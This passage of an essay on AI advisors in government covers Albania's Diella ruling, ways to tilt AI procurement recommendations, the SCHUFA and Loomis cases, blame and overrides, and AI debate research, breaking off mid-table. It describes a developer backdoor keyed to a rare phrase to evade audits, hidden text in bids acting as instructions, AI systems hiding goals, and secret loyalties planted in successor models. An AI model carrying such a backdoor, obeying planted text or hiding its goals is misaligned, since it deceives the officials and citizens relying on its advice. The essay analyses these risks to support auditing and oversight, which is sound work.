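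Judges Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi dissented. *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports their argument that a minister has to be a human being who bears political and legal responsibility, and that presenting software as a minister is more than a matter of image because it conflicts with the law on how the government is organised. Another judge agreed with the result but thought the majority should have stopped once it found that the provisions were not general rules. He warned that the extra reasoning might make it harder for others to bring such cases later.

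After this ruling, Diella holds no legal office, and an official who uses it remains responsible for the result. The decrees stay in force, so Rama may keep calling it a minister. The court did not rule on the merits, so it did not decide whether the constitution permits such a decree, and lawyers may dispute how far the court's conditions on AI are binding.

The ruling also concerns only formal authority. If Diella one day ranked the bids in 300 tenders and a procurement officer signed the top-ranked bid every time, then by the court's principle the officer would have kept and used the power throughout. But real authority might have shifted to whoever shaped the rankings. The court's finding that the program cannot act independently makes it more important to know who shapes them.

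### Five ways to tilt a tender

If 12 companies bid to resurface a road and an AI system recommends one of them, at least five parties could affect the recommendation.

The **model's developer** could train it to prefer certain bids. Auditors can easily find a crude preference for one company by swapping the companies' names in 200 old bids and checking whether the scores change. To avoid this test, the developer could train the model to favour any bid that contains a particular phrase. If the phrase turns up by chance in one ordinary bid in a million, auditors who test 10,000 bids have about a 1% chance of seeing it. They would do better to examine the training data and code, but a government that buys access to a commercial model seldom sees either.

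The **cloud host**, whose computers run the model, could substitute an altered version or change its answers. Auditors could detect this by sending the same questions at unpredictable times and comparing the answers with those of a trusted copy running elsewhere, if the developer gave them one. This check would not detect a host that only read the questions, which could reveal what the government planned to buy. The host could also threaten to cut off the service, which might influence a government without changing any recommendation. *Zhvillimi teknologjik në epokën e inteligjencës artificiale*, an Albanian analysis, notes that a state can use AI widely while others control the models and cloud services from abroad, and recommends avoiding unnecessary dependence on one supplier.

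The operating agency has the easiest access to the system. Its staff could leave a document out of the file or edit a score before the procurement officer saw it. To prevent this, the system could record every input and output in a log that a different body keeps, so that auditors can rerun the recorded inputs and compare the results.

Where there is no log, auditors can look at who wins. Suppose a company would win 20% of its tenders on merit and interference raises this to 30%. Over 50 tenders it would win about 15 instead of 10, but an honest system would give it 15 or more about 6% of the time by luck, so an audit of 50 such companies would wrongly flag about three. Over 200 tenders it would win about 60 instead of 40, which would happen by luck less than once in 1,000 times. However, 200 tenders may take years, and the test requires knowing what share the company deserved to win, perhaps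 from human experts scoring a sample of the bids.

**Whoever writes the instructions or supplies the data** can tilt a tender even if the software works as intended. If the instructions give 40% of the marks for experience with projects over €10 million, and only one bidder has any, the system will correctly rank that bidder first. Someone could also alter the register of companies' past performance, or a bidder could hide text in its documents that the model would treat as an instruction. Auditors can compare the criteria with those for similar roads, check the register against the original records and search bids for hidden text. Rama's promise that losing bidders may inspect every page would help most against such manipulation, if they can see the instructions as well as the bids. It would help less against a preference hidden in the model by its developer, especially where the model judges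 something as vague as the "quality" of a proposal.

The ruler can usually control the system without touching it himself. He can appoint the head of the agency, choose the supplier, decide which tenders the AI handles, and give orders by telephone. Requiring a written reason and a signature for every change to the system would help, because auditors could then treat a shift in its recommendations with no recorded change to the system as a warning. They would also depend on staff willing to report improper orders.

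When the recommendations look biased, auditors can find the cause by replacing the instructions, data and model one at a time. If the bias disappears with different instructions, the instructions caused it. If it remains with new instructions and fresh data but disappears with another company's model, the original model is the likely source. This requires access to all three, which AKSHI would currently have to grant.

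### Secret loyalties and exclusive access

The most worrying version of this problem involves AI far more capable than Diella. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that such systems could let a very small group seize a state, even an established democracy. It gives three reasons. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only them. Somebody could give AI a *secret loyalty*, so that it appears to serve the law or the public while working for one person or group. And a few people could have *exclusive access* to superhuman abilities in strategy, persuasion, weapons design or hacking.

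Exclusive access applies most directly to an advisor, because good advice is all it requires. Forethought mentions using it for propaganda, political strategy and finding legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. Opponents could not question a president's private advisor themselves, the way President Lee's opponents questioned Gemini.

Unlike an AI that acts on its own, a secretly loyal advisor can act on its loyalty only through people who follow its advice. Forethought points to experiments in which AI systems hid their true goals until they had a chance to act on them, and expects secret loyalties to be very hard to detect when the developer is technically far ahead of its inspectors. In its worst case, the head of an AI company orders AI systems working as engineers to plant the loyalty in the next generation of systems. Those systems pass it on to the successors they design, and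 no other human ever knows.

There are good grounds for scepticism. The argument depends on AI that surpasses top human experts at the things that matter for seizing power, and Forethought accepts that people disagree about when or whether this will happen. A secret loyalty is also risky for the person who plants it, because engineers talk and rivals inspect each other's products. Forethought answers that AI systems doing the engineering would not talk, but this works only once a company has replaced most of the humans who could notice. Until then, the danger looks much more like ordinary fraud, which human employees could witness. Competition should also reduce the risk. Forethought agrees that the risk is much higher with one leading AI project than with several, though it thinks company executives or senior officials could still abuse their position in either case.

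It also concedes that a powerful leader might remove many of its proposed safeguards on the way to taking power. That seems to me its most serious weakness, because the safeguards are meant to restrain the people best placed to abandon them. The argument is therefore stronger as a list of things to inspect before a government depends on a system than as a prediction.

### Whose advisor is it?

An advisor controlled by the ruler does a different kind of damage from one controlled by its maker. Suppose a president wants to postpone an election he expects to lose. A superhuman advisor loyal to him finds a legal pretext, predicts which judges will object and drafts a persuasive speech. He considers its suggestions, rejects some and acts on the rest. He has real as well as formal authority, so the advisor has not become a ruler in any sense. The citizens are worse off because he is in control.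 As with an oracle, limiting the AI to advice protects them from rule by the AI but not from misuse by the person who controls it.

Now suppose that the company that made the advisor controls it. The advisor gives a different president excellent advice on 995 questions out of 1,000 and tilted advice on the other five, such as how to regulate AI companies and whether to renew the company's contract. She has done nothing wrong and probably never finds out. On those five questions the company has the real authority. As in the earlier model of when to override, compromised advice could do far more damage than honest mistakes. If voters remove her, her successor inherits the same advisor.

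The first president also has every reason to keep inspectors away, so any check has to come from people he does not control. The second would welcome an inspection but may not have anyone able to carry it out, so the maker's influence is easier to discuss openly but harder to find.

Rules that stop a ruler from misusing an advisor can also give the company that builds it more power over the government. Forethought recommends that AI companies build in rules against helping with coups, including some that a government could not remove alone. Such rules might have stopped the first president. But a company that can make an advisor refuse a president's unlawful requests can also make it refuse lawful ones, and in a small country that company will usually be foreign. A government can avoid most of the company's influence by running its own copy of the model and writing all the instructions, although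 any loyalty hidden in the model would remain. Doing so also removes one of its citizens' protections against a bad ruler.

An auditor who answers to parliament and can examine the model, the instructions and the logs would help protect against both the suppliers and the government. Albania's Constitutional Court made the narrower requirement that institutions be able to suspend a system when its data may be compromised. If AKSHI or the prime minister holds the power to suspend, it may protect the government from its suppliers, but it will do little for a losing bidder who suspects the government.

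## The SCHUFA ruling and who answers for a decision that rests on advice

Albania's Constitutional Court held that the official who has a power stays responsible for using it, however much a machine helps. Under this rule, an official who signs whatever the system recommends answers for choices she did not really make, while the people who shaped the recommendations may owe nobody an explanation. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, dealt with a small version of this problem in a case about a loan.

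### A score that counted as a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that rates consumers' creditworthiness. It scores how likely a person is to repay a loan based on how people with similar characteristics behaved. A lender turned down a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but would not disclose which factors it had used or how much each counted, which it regarded as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

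In October 2018 OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint 20 months later. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice how to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents.

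The Court of Justice of the EU, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), rejected SCHUFA's argument that only the lender had made a decision. Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it significantly affects the person. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's calculation was automated, so the second condition was met. The third depended on how lenders used scores, and the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was poor. The Court of Justice concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the score plays "a determining role" in granting credit.

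The court's main practical reason was a gap in legal protection. People subject to an automated decision can demand meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could demand this information from the bank, which generally did not have it, but not from SCHUFA, which did. By treating the score as a decision, the court gave SCHUFA the duty to explain it.

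The ruling also means that agencies may not produce such scores unless one of the three exceptions applies. According to Michalsons, a law firm, the case went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether German law provides one. The judges there had already expressed serious doubts, because the German statute regulates the use of credit scores, not their production. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice added that giving someone a complex formula does not count as an explanation. A company that claims trade secrecy must let a regulator or court weigh its interest against the person's.

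In the terms Aghion and Tirole used for firms, the lender had formal authority over the loan, and the court looked for real authority, though its test measures that only roughly. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how lenders behave. A commentary published by Mondaq raises the question of what it means in practice for a lender to "draw strongly" on a score.

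Suppose two banks each receive 100 applications with poor scores and refuse 95 of them. The first checks every applicant's income and debts itself and would have refused 90 of the same people without a score. The second checks almost nothing and would have refused 30. The score therefore changed about five decisions at the first bank and 65 at the second. A court that sees only that both banks refuse almost all such applicants cannot tell them apart. Showing the difference would require the banks to have staff judge a sample of applications without the score and compare the results.

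A rejected applicant could never run that test, so the court's rough version protects her better than a precise one she would have to prove. But the rough version may also count advice as a decision when the person receiving it thinks independently and usually agrees with it.

### A score that a judge may consider

Seven years earlier, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had reached a different result about a score that influenced a prison sentence. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The judge received a report with risk scores from COMPAS, a Northpointe program that rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record. He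 sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

Northpointe also treated its method as a trade secret, and Loomis argued that this denied him due process because he could not challenge the method's accuracy. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he had seen the same report as the judge and could check the 21 questions and answers listed in it, including how often the police had arrested him.

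The court did limit the use of such scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. Judges must also explain other factors that independently support the sentence. Reports that include the scores must warn judges that the method is secret, that it identifies high-risk groups and not individuals, that some studies suggest it overrates the risk posed by minority offenders, and that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.

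If a judge gives a risk score any weight at all, it will be decisive in some close cases, and if it never is, there is no point in giving it to her. Suppose she adds up points and sends people to prison if they reach eight. A defendant gets four points for the offence, three for his criminal record and two for the risk score, so he goes to prison with nine. The score was the smallest of the three factors, and the other two are good reasons for a long sentence, but without it he would have had seven points and stayed out.

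The trial judge said afterwards that he would have given Loomis exactly the same sentence without COMPAS. This may well be true, since the report listed 12 previous arrests and Loomis's own lawyer told the Supreme Court that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned the program. But a judge swayed by the score would probably say the same and could sincerely believe it. The trial judge could have settled the matter only by writing down a provisional sentence before he looked at the score.

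Two members of the court agreed with the result but worried about how judges would apply it. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may *consider* COMPAS but may not *rely* on it, and that her colleagues had used the words interchangeably. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record in each case. She also thought the court had not understood COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how it worked and received few answers, yet had refused to let Northpointe file a brief explaining it.

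The law professor Christopher Slobogin doubted that the warnings would have much effect. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* quotes him as saying that a high score will still make a minimum sentence much less likely, other things being equal.

COMPAS was far from superhuman. Abrahamson cited one study that found it 71% accurate, and another in which sex, age, age at first arrest and number of previous arrests predicted arrests just as well. A judge with Loomis's file already knew all four, so the score added little, though it could make the judge's conclusion look more scientific.

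The Wisconsin rule would be worse at identifying who really decides if the advisor were much better. A minister could follow the advisor on every question and still satisfy the court, as long as she could state independent reasons for each result. The advisor could supply those reasons, since a good recommendation usually has good reasons behind it. She would probably fail the European test, but so would a minister who did all her own work and reached the same answers, so that test may be too strict.

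Neither case applies to most government decisions. Article 22 protects individuals from decisions about them. It might apply if a minister refused someone a residence permit because of a score, but closing a rural hospital is not a decision about any particular patient. The people affected would have no right under Article 22 to learn how the advisor reached its recommendation.

### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

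Accountability laundering means using advice to make a decision look as if nobody in particular is answerable for it. The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham describe a closely related wrong in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019). Someone launders her agency when she uses a technology to take some action and then lets it stop others from demanding an account of what went wrong. Their examples include Facebook's automated advertising categories, software that evaluates schoolteachers, and risk scores in sentencing.

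On this definition, relying on a machine is not wrong in itself. Suppose a benefits office rejects 4,000 claims on a system's recommendation. If the director announces that she chose the system knowing it would wrongly reject about 200 people, and that she thought this acceptable, she has laundered nothing, and voters can judge her choice. If she instead tells the 200 that the system found them ineligible, she is using it to hide her choice. The office makes the same number of mistakes in both cases, but the victims know whom to hold responsible only in the first.

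Blame can also fall on someone who had very little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, she argues, the nearest human in an automated system may absorb the blame and protect the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a control-room light suggested it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators. Something similar happened after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, later pleaded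 guilty to endangerment.

The Uber driver was partly responsible, since watching the road was her job. But people are bad at watching a machine that almost never fails, and the company had designed a job that required them to do so. An official who approves an AI's recommendations may be in a similar position. If she has 200 cases to decide in an eight-hour day, she has less than two and a half minutes for each. She has the right to overrule any recommendation but doesn't have time to find out which ones are wrong. If the newspapers report a wrong decision, she may be blamed because she signed it.

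The same arrangement can let senior people escape responsibility and leave junior people with a crushing share of the blame. The minister who bought the system says a trained human approved each case, and the human says the system recommended it. Aghion and Tirole noted the view among legal specialists that liability should follow real authority. Here that would mean asking who chose the system, who set the number of cases per day, and who could have changed either.

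### What blame does to overrides

How an official uses her veto depends on how much blame she expects for different mistakes. Suppose she expects 3 units of blame for a mistake she made by overriding the advice, and 1 unit for a mistake she made by following it. This is plausible because people would probably see a mistake as reckless if she had ignored an excellent system, but as bad luck if she had followed it. If she thinks the advice has a probability *q* of being wrong, her expected blame is 3(1 − *q*) for overriding it and *q* for following it. She will therefore override it only if *q* is above 75%.

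This harms the public whenever *q* is between 50% and 75%. In 100 cases where the official correctly believes the advice is 60% likely to be wrong, she can expect 40 mistakes and 120 units of blame if she always overrides it, or 60 mistakes and 60 units of blame if she always follows it. She follows it to reduce her blame, and 20 more people get the wrong decision than if she had overridden it.

If a wrong override costs *a* and a wrong act of following costs *b*, her threshold is

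*a* / (*a* + *b*).

The threshold is the same whether both penalties are 1 or both are 3, but their size also affects how hard the minister works. In the earlier example, her advisor was wrong in about 11% of their disagreements. Suppose she could learn the truth about any of these cases in an hour. The last column of the table shows how much blame she would avoid by doing so.

| Cost of a wrong override | Cost of wrongly following | Overrides when *q* is above | Gain from an hour's check |
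|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 75% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.11 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 3 | 25% | 0.33 |

Equal and fairly heavy blame gives the best result here, because the official overrides at the right point and has three times as much reason to check. Blaming people more for following advice than for overriding it also encourages checking, but it makes them reject good advice. If the advice is 30% likely to be wrong, an official in the last row will override it and be wrong 70% of the time.

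The 75% in the first row is also how confident Quigley wanted people to be before disobeying an authority. He meant this threshold to correct for their bias towards their own judgement. Fear of blame doesn't justify the threshold, but it would produce the same behaviour, so we cannot tell from a low rate of overriding whether people are correcting for bias or avoiding blame.

### Cover for judges and cheats

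There is some evidence that advice changes decisions by shifting blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Alex Albright studied bail decisions in the United States, where judges received an algorithm's recommendation in only some cases. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 40% in marginal cases. Judges may learn something from the algorithm's predictions of risk, but Albright found that the recommendation had a separate effect.

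Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protects judges from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody finds out if she jails someone who would have done no harm. Judges who fear blame will therefore jail too many people, and a recommendation to release reduces the blame they would face for the visible mistake. The results are consistent with this explanation but do not rule out others, such as judges treating the recommendation as the wishes of the legislature.

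If she is right, the shield may have done some good by offsetting judges' existing fear of blame. A judge who is too frightened to release harmless people is not exercising the independent judgement that defenders of human control have in mind. But whoever sets the risk level at which the algorithm recommends release gains influence over judges without telling them anything new. Changing that level could change hundreds of decisions, even though each judge would still sign her own.

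Nils Köbis and colleagues studied a related temptation in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Their 13 studies involved more than 8,000 people. In the main task, participants rolled a die and earned more for reporting a higher number. About 95% were honest when they reported the result themselves, compared with about 75% when they had to give explicit rules to a machine that reported for them. Other participants just set the machine's goal on a scale from accuracy to profit, and only 12% to 16% kept it fully honest.

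Setting a goal let people profit from lies that they never had to tell or even describe. The researchers also compared how human and machine agents responded to openly dishonest instructions. Human agents fully complied in a minority of cases, while the language models usually obeyed.

These participants were delegating a task, not asking for advice, and the stakes were small. But an official can give an advisor a vague goal just as easily. Suppose a minister wants to cut disability payments and does not much mind if some genuine claimants lose them. If she ordered her staff to reject valid claims, some would refuse and one might call a journalist. But if she asks an advisor for the fastest lawful way to cut spending by 15%, it may recommend a longer form and a shorter deadline. Genuine claimants then drop out, and she can say she followed expert advice. This accountability laundering leaves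 her real authority intact, since she gets what she wanted and escapes the blame.

### Human oversight and the future of Article 22

The EU's AI Act addresses the problem through rules on human oversight. Article 14 requires companies that make high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. She must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the system makes recommendations. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

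The second duty matters as much as the first, because an overseer without time or support is a moral crumple zone. But the Act does not say how long she should have for each case or how often she should disagree. Wisconsin's corrections department expected staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases. An override rate far below the expected one is a useful warning, but a required rate would do harm as advice improved. The minister's advisor is wrong on only 50 questions in 1,000. If she had to override it on 10% of them, 50 of her 100 overrides would be mistakes even if she caught every error.

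Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. The Society for Computers & Law's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes a May 2026 deal that set a new timetable for high-risk systems. The *National Law Review* reported that the change took effect in July and moved the duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers credit scoring, many public benefits, policing, migration and the courts, but not general policy advice to a minister. A Cabinet's AI advisor could therefore fall outside the high-risk rules.

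In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Court of Justice treats Article 22 as a ban that applies even if nobody complains. If the article only listed when automated decisions are allowed, companies could more easily argue that theirs qualified.

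National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, have resisted. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that the governments' first compromise text appeared to drop the change to the article's structure. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, says that the second version also keeps the prohibition.

That version does make a concession to business. A company may make an automated decision when this is necessary for a contract, and a recital, which guides interpretation, would clarify that automation can count as necessary even if a human could also make the decision. A bank could then rely on this exception even if its staff could assess loans themselves. Customers would still have the right to ask for a human to intervene, but a human would get involved only after they complained.

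The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists the main changes, and none of them is to Article 22. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, published on 22 October, reports that talks on the final text could not start until the European Parliament had settled its position. The SCHUFA ruling therefore still stands, and it will probably survive if the Council's approach to Article 22 prevails.

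### Reasons, logs and liability

Requiring officials to give reasons in their own words is the oldest remedy. It gives appeal courts something to review, and an official who has to write down why a claim fails may notice that it doesn't. But reasons can be given after the decision, as the trial judge's assurance in the Loomis case was, and a language model can write a fluent paragraph for any result in seconds, so the reasons may not be the official's own. If an office handled 200 cases a day and each needed ten minutes of writing, the work would take more than 33 hours a day, so the office would have to reserve the rule for serious cases or hire many more people.

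The remedy works better if the official records a provisional answer before she sees the advice, because she then has to explain any change of mind in her reasons. For a prison sentence, this would take a judge a few minutes.

Logging overrides takes less work because software can do it automatically, but a badly designed log makes the blame problem worse. Suppose an office handles 1,000 yes/no cases. Officials override the advice in 50 cases and are wrong in 4 of them. They follow it in the other 950 and are wrong in 30. If managers review only the overrides, they find four mistakes, all by officials who rejected the advice. They do not see that the other 46 overrides each corrected an error, or that officials followed wrong advice in 30 other cases, so officials will soon learn to stop overriding.

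Managers should therefore also review a random sample of the cases in which officials followed the advice. About 3% of those were wrong, so a sample of 100 would probably contain about three missed errors. If officials must give written reasons for departing from the advice, they should sometimes have to give reasons for following it too.

A penalty for following bad advice would raise *b*, the cost in the second column of the earlier table, and so encourage checking. It is fairest where the official could have found the mistake from the case papers. With a superhuman advisor she often could not, and then she would be punished for bad luck and learn to avoid difficult cases. It would be better to make the organisation liable, because it chooses the system and decides how many cases each person handles. A ministry that had to compensate every wrongly rejected claimant could work out whether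 more staff would cost less than its mistakes.

The SCHUFA approach makes the supplier of the advice answerable as well. A supplier can explain its method and correct it for thousands of people at once, which a bank clerk cannot do. But it cannot know how much each customer relies on its advice, and a foreign supplier may be hard to sue. A government that buys an advisor could address both problems in the contract by describing how officials use the recommendations and requiring the supplier to accept local courts.

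### Human advisors have always been shields

A sceptic might reply that people have always shifted blame onto advisors, and that an AI advisor would only be another one to blame. Medieval and early modern rebels often claimed to be loyal to a king whom evil counsellors had misled, which let them oppose his policy without committing themselves to opposing him. Company directors hire consultants partly so that they can point to a report when they close a factory. Ministers cite legal advice that they refuse to publish.

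That is largely true, but a leader who has to hand over full logs of her exchanges with a machine would have more trouble avoiding responsibility for a decision than one who consulted a friend. An official can deny what he told the minister in private, and the minister can misremember what she asked. With full logs, an inquiry can read the exact question and answer.

But human advisors who shield a decision-maker from blame can themselves be made to answer. A parliament can summon the consultant or the civil servant and ask who wrote the terms of reference, whether the minister pressed for a particular conclusion, and what the first draft said. To protect his reputation and career, the advisor may reveal that he warned against the plan. An AI system loses nothing by being blamed. It is also cheap enough to use as cover for every small decision, while a consultant's fee is worth paying only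 for large ones.

The British monarchy shows how a political system can handle a ruler who always follows advice. Britain accepted that its monarch had stopped deciding and moved responsibility to the ministers who did. By convention, the monarch acts on ministers' advice. No monarch has refused assent to a bill passed by Parliament since 1708, when Queen Anne did so on her ministers' advice. Nobody blames the monarch for the resulting laws, but the arrangement avoids accountability laundering because the ministers answer to Parliament and voters can remove them.

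A government cannot do the same with an AI advisor, because dismissing or voting out a program punishes nobody. The government can shift responsibility only to people or organizations, such as the minister who chose the advisor, the agency that runs it or the company that built it.

Excellent advice makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for a bad decision. An official who follows a system that is right 95% of the time has a good defence when it is wrong, and if she could not have spotted the error, she deserves no blame. The people harmed still need a correction, and perhaps compensation, even if nobody was at fault. Several countries already compensate people for rare vaccine injuries without requiring them to prove negligence. Under a similar scheme for AI advice, the minister would answer for her decision to rely on the system and for whether she kept checking that it was still reliable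 enough.

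## Competing advisors as a safeguard: multiple advocacy and AI debate

A rival advisor could expose bad advice before a decision, whereas courts, auditors and compensation schemes deal with it after somebody has acted on it. A minister who hears two superhuman advisors argue may not need to know as much as either of them, as long as she can tell which one deserves to win.

### George's multiple advocacy

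The political scientist Alexander George set out the fullest plan for using rival human advisors in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972). He examined how American presidents had decided whether to make commitments, intervene or escalate, and identified nine ways the policy-making process could go wrong. Government departments already disagreed, and he wanted presidents to make use of that. Under his plan, the president must make sure that somebody argues for each serious option, give extra help to advocates who have fewer resources, and correct failures in the process before they affect his choice.

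Renshon and Renshon (2008), in *The Theory and Practice of Foreign Policy Decision Making*, list the conditions for multiple advocacy to work. The advocates' views must really differ, and none of them may have a large advantage in influence, competence, information, analytical resources or skill at persuasion. The president has to take part and allow enough time for argument. He acts as a "magistrate" who hears the advocates and decides, while a "custodian" manages the process for him. If the defence secretary has 200 analysts and the main doubter has three, the custodian should get the doubter more analysts.

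George gave the custodian's job to the president's national security advisor. He thought the person in that job should not also advise on policy, defend it in public, look after the president's personal power or carry out decisions. A manager who wants a particular result can get it by choosing who speaks and when.

Destler (1972), in *Comment*, objected that George had defined this role carefully but paid very little attention to how anyone would get the leverage to perform it. A custodian who gives no advice and carries out no decisions has little to bargain with when a defence secretary ignores him. Destler also quoted Theodore Sorensen, an aide to President Kennedy, who observed that a president choosing between conflicting advice is also choosing between advisers, and so will be slow to overrule a Cabinet member whose pride is at stake.

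In his *Rejoinder to “Comment” by I. M. Destler*, George named several crises in which he thought multiple advocacy had helped to curb questionable options, including Indochina in 1954, Laos in 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis. He added that Destler had not addressed the costs of the existing system, in which tight presidential control might shut out other views and strengthen the president against Congress. George's examples suggest that argument among advisors can help, but they are weaker evidence that a neutral manager can bring about such argument.

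### A mission approved in the sceptic's absence

In April 1980 President Jimmy Carter approved a military mission to rescue American hostages in Iran. Renshon and Renshon note that he held the final meeting immediately after the mission's only sceptic, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, left town. To protect secrecy, the planners also skipped the "murder board", a panel of experienced officers who look for enough flaws to kill a plan, so the people who designed the mission also reviewed it. The mission failed in the desert and eight servicemen died. An official inquiry named the lack of independent review as a possible cause.

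Vance's absence may not have changed the outcome, because Carter heard his objections a few days later and went ahead anyway. But by then Vance was asking the president to reverse a decision, which is harder than influencing one he was still making.

Carter's government started close to George's model. In *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian* (1988), Moens studied four decisions from the government's first two years and found the model's basic principles sound. However, the method did not produce several options when the advisors already broadly agreed. In those cases the custodian could improve the discussion by joining it, which George had warned against. Moens thought the method broke down when the custodian, Zbigniew Brzezinski, stopped allowing information and argument to flow freely. A later book by Moens traces Brzezinski's change from neutral broker to advocate.

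After three decades of research, the results were similarly mixed. George and Stern (2002), in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, concluded that practices associated with multiple advocacy had helped uncover avoidable errors, but that the method was hard to evaluate because governments had applied it so unevenly. George was reviewing his own idea, so the favourable finding deserves some caution. Too much disagreement also does damage. Mintz and Wayne, in *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision Making*, describe groups whose members hold so many conflicting views that the result is quarrels, confusion and leaks.

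Software could meet some of George's conditions more easily than people can. A custodian can give two AI advisors the same documents, computing time and word limit. Sorensen's problem also shrinks, because a president can reject a program's advice without offending a Cabinet member. The custodian would still have to be neutral, since whoever words the question and picks the models can influence the result.

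### How AI debate works

The AI version began as a way to train systems that know more than their trainers. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* describes it as a scheme for safely receiving advice from highly capable AI. In the basic game, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out in *AI safety via debate*, there are five steps:

1. Two AI agents see the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and the answers may be the same.
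3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each learns to maximise its own chance of winning.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a person who asks two agents where to go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first agent objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that express service takes only two weeks. The person had not thought of the passport, and now needs to judge only the last point in the argument.

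The method in "AI safety via debate" depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, an agent that lies will usually lose, and training will push both agents towards honesty. After training, users can skip the debate and read only the answer, though a minister might prefer to keep the debate.

A weak judge can settle surprisingly large questions in this way. Suppose that one advisor claims a million invoices add up to €4 billion and its rival denies it. The minister cannot add them all up. Instead, the advisor has to give a total for each half of the pile, and the rival says which half-total is false. They then split that half, and so on. After 20 rounds they reach a single invoice, which she can read. (Irving and colleagues use the same trick to count prime numbers.)

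Debate could also help with the 40-step plan for cutting unemployment. The minister's staff cannot search all the combinations of steps, but a rival advisor could, and it could name the three steps that together make food imports depend on one company's software. The minister could then investigate that one claim.

The 2018 experiment was much simpler. A program that tried to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels was right 59.4% of the time. When two opponents chose the pixels, one of them arguing for a false digit, its accuracy rose to 88.9%. But the debater arguing for the false digit could not fake pixels, and the judge was a program with no opinions that a debater could appeal to. Irving and colleagues worried that human judges might believe whatever they wanted to hear, or fail to follow a long argument even when each step was clear.

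### Whether debate helps people find the truth

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI advisor argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

Early results were encouraging when the debaters knew something the judge did not. Akbir Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that people answering questions about a story they could not read were right 88% of the time after a debate between AI models that could read it, against 60% without help. Judges' accuracy rose as the debaters got stronger, according to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). With a single advisor, however, judges agreed more often as the advisor got stronger, so they made more mistakes when it was defending a wrong answer (see *Confirmation bias*). Another 2024 study, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, used weaker AI models as judges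 and found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when the judge could see all the relevant information.

More recent experiments have tested people who already hold mistaken beliefs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after help.

| Judges | One advisor | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| People judging claims about COVID-19 (Rahman and colleagues) | 61.4 → 60.0 | 63.2 → 70.1 |
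| People judging unfamiliar technology (Carro and colleagues) | 51.3 → 48.8 | 41.3 → 57.6 |
| The AI model Claude Sonnet 4 (Carro and colleagues) | 84.4 → 76.6 | 85.3 → 79.0 |

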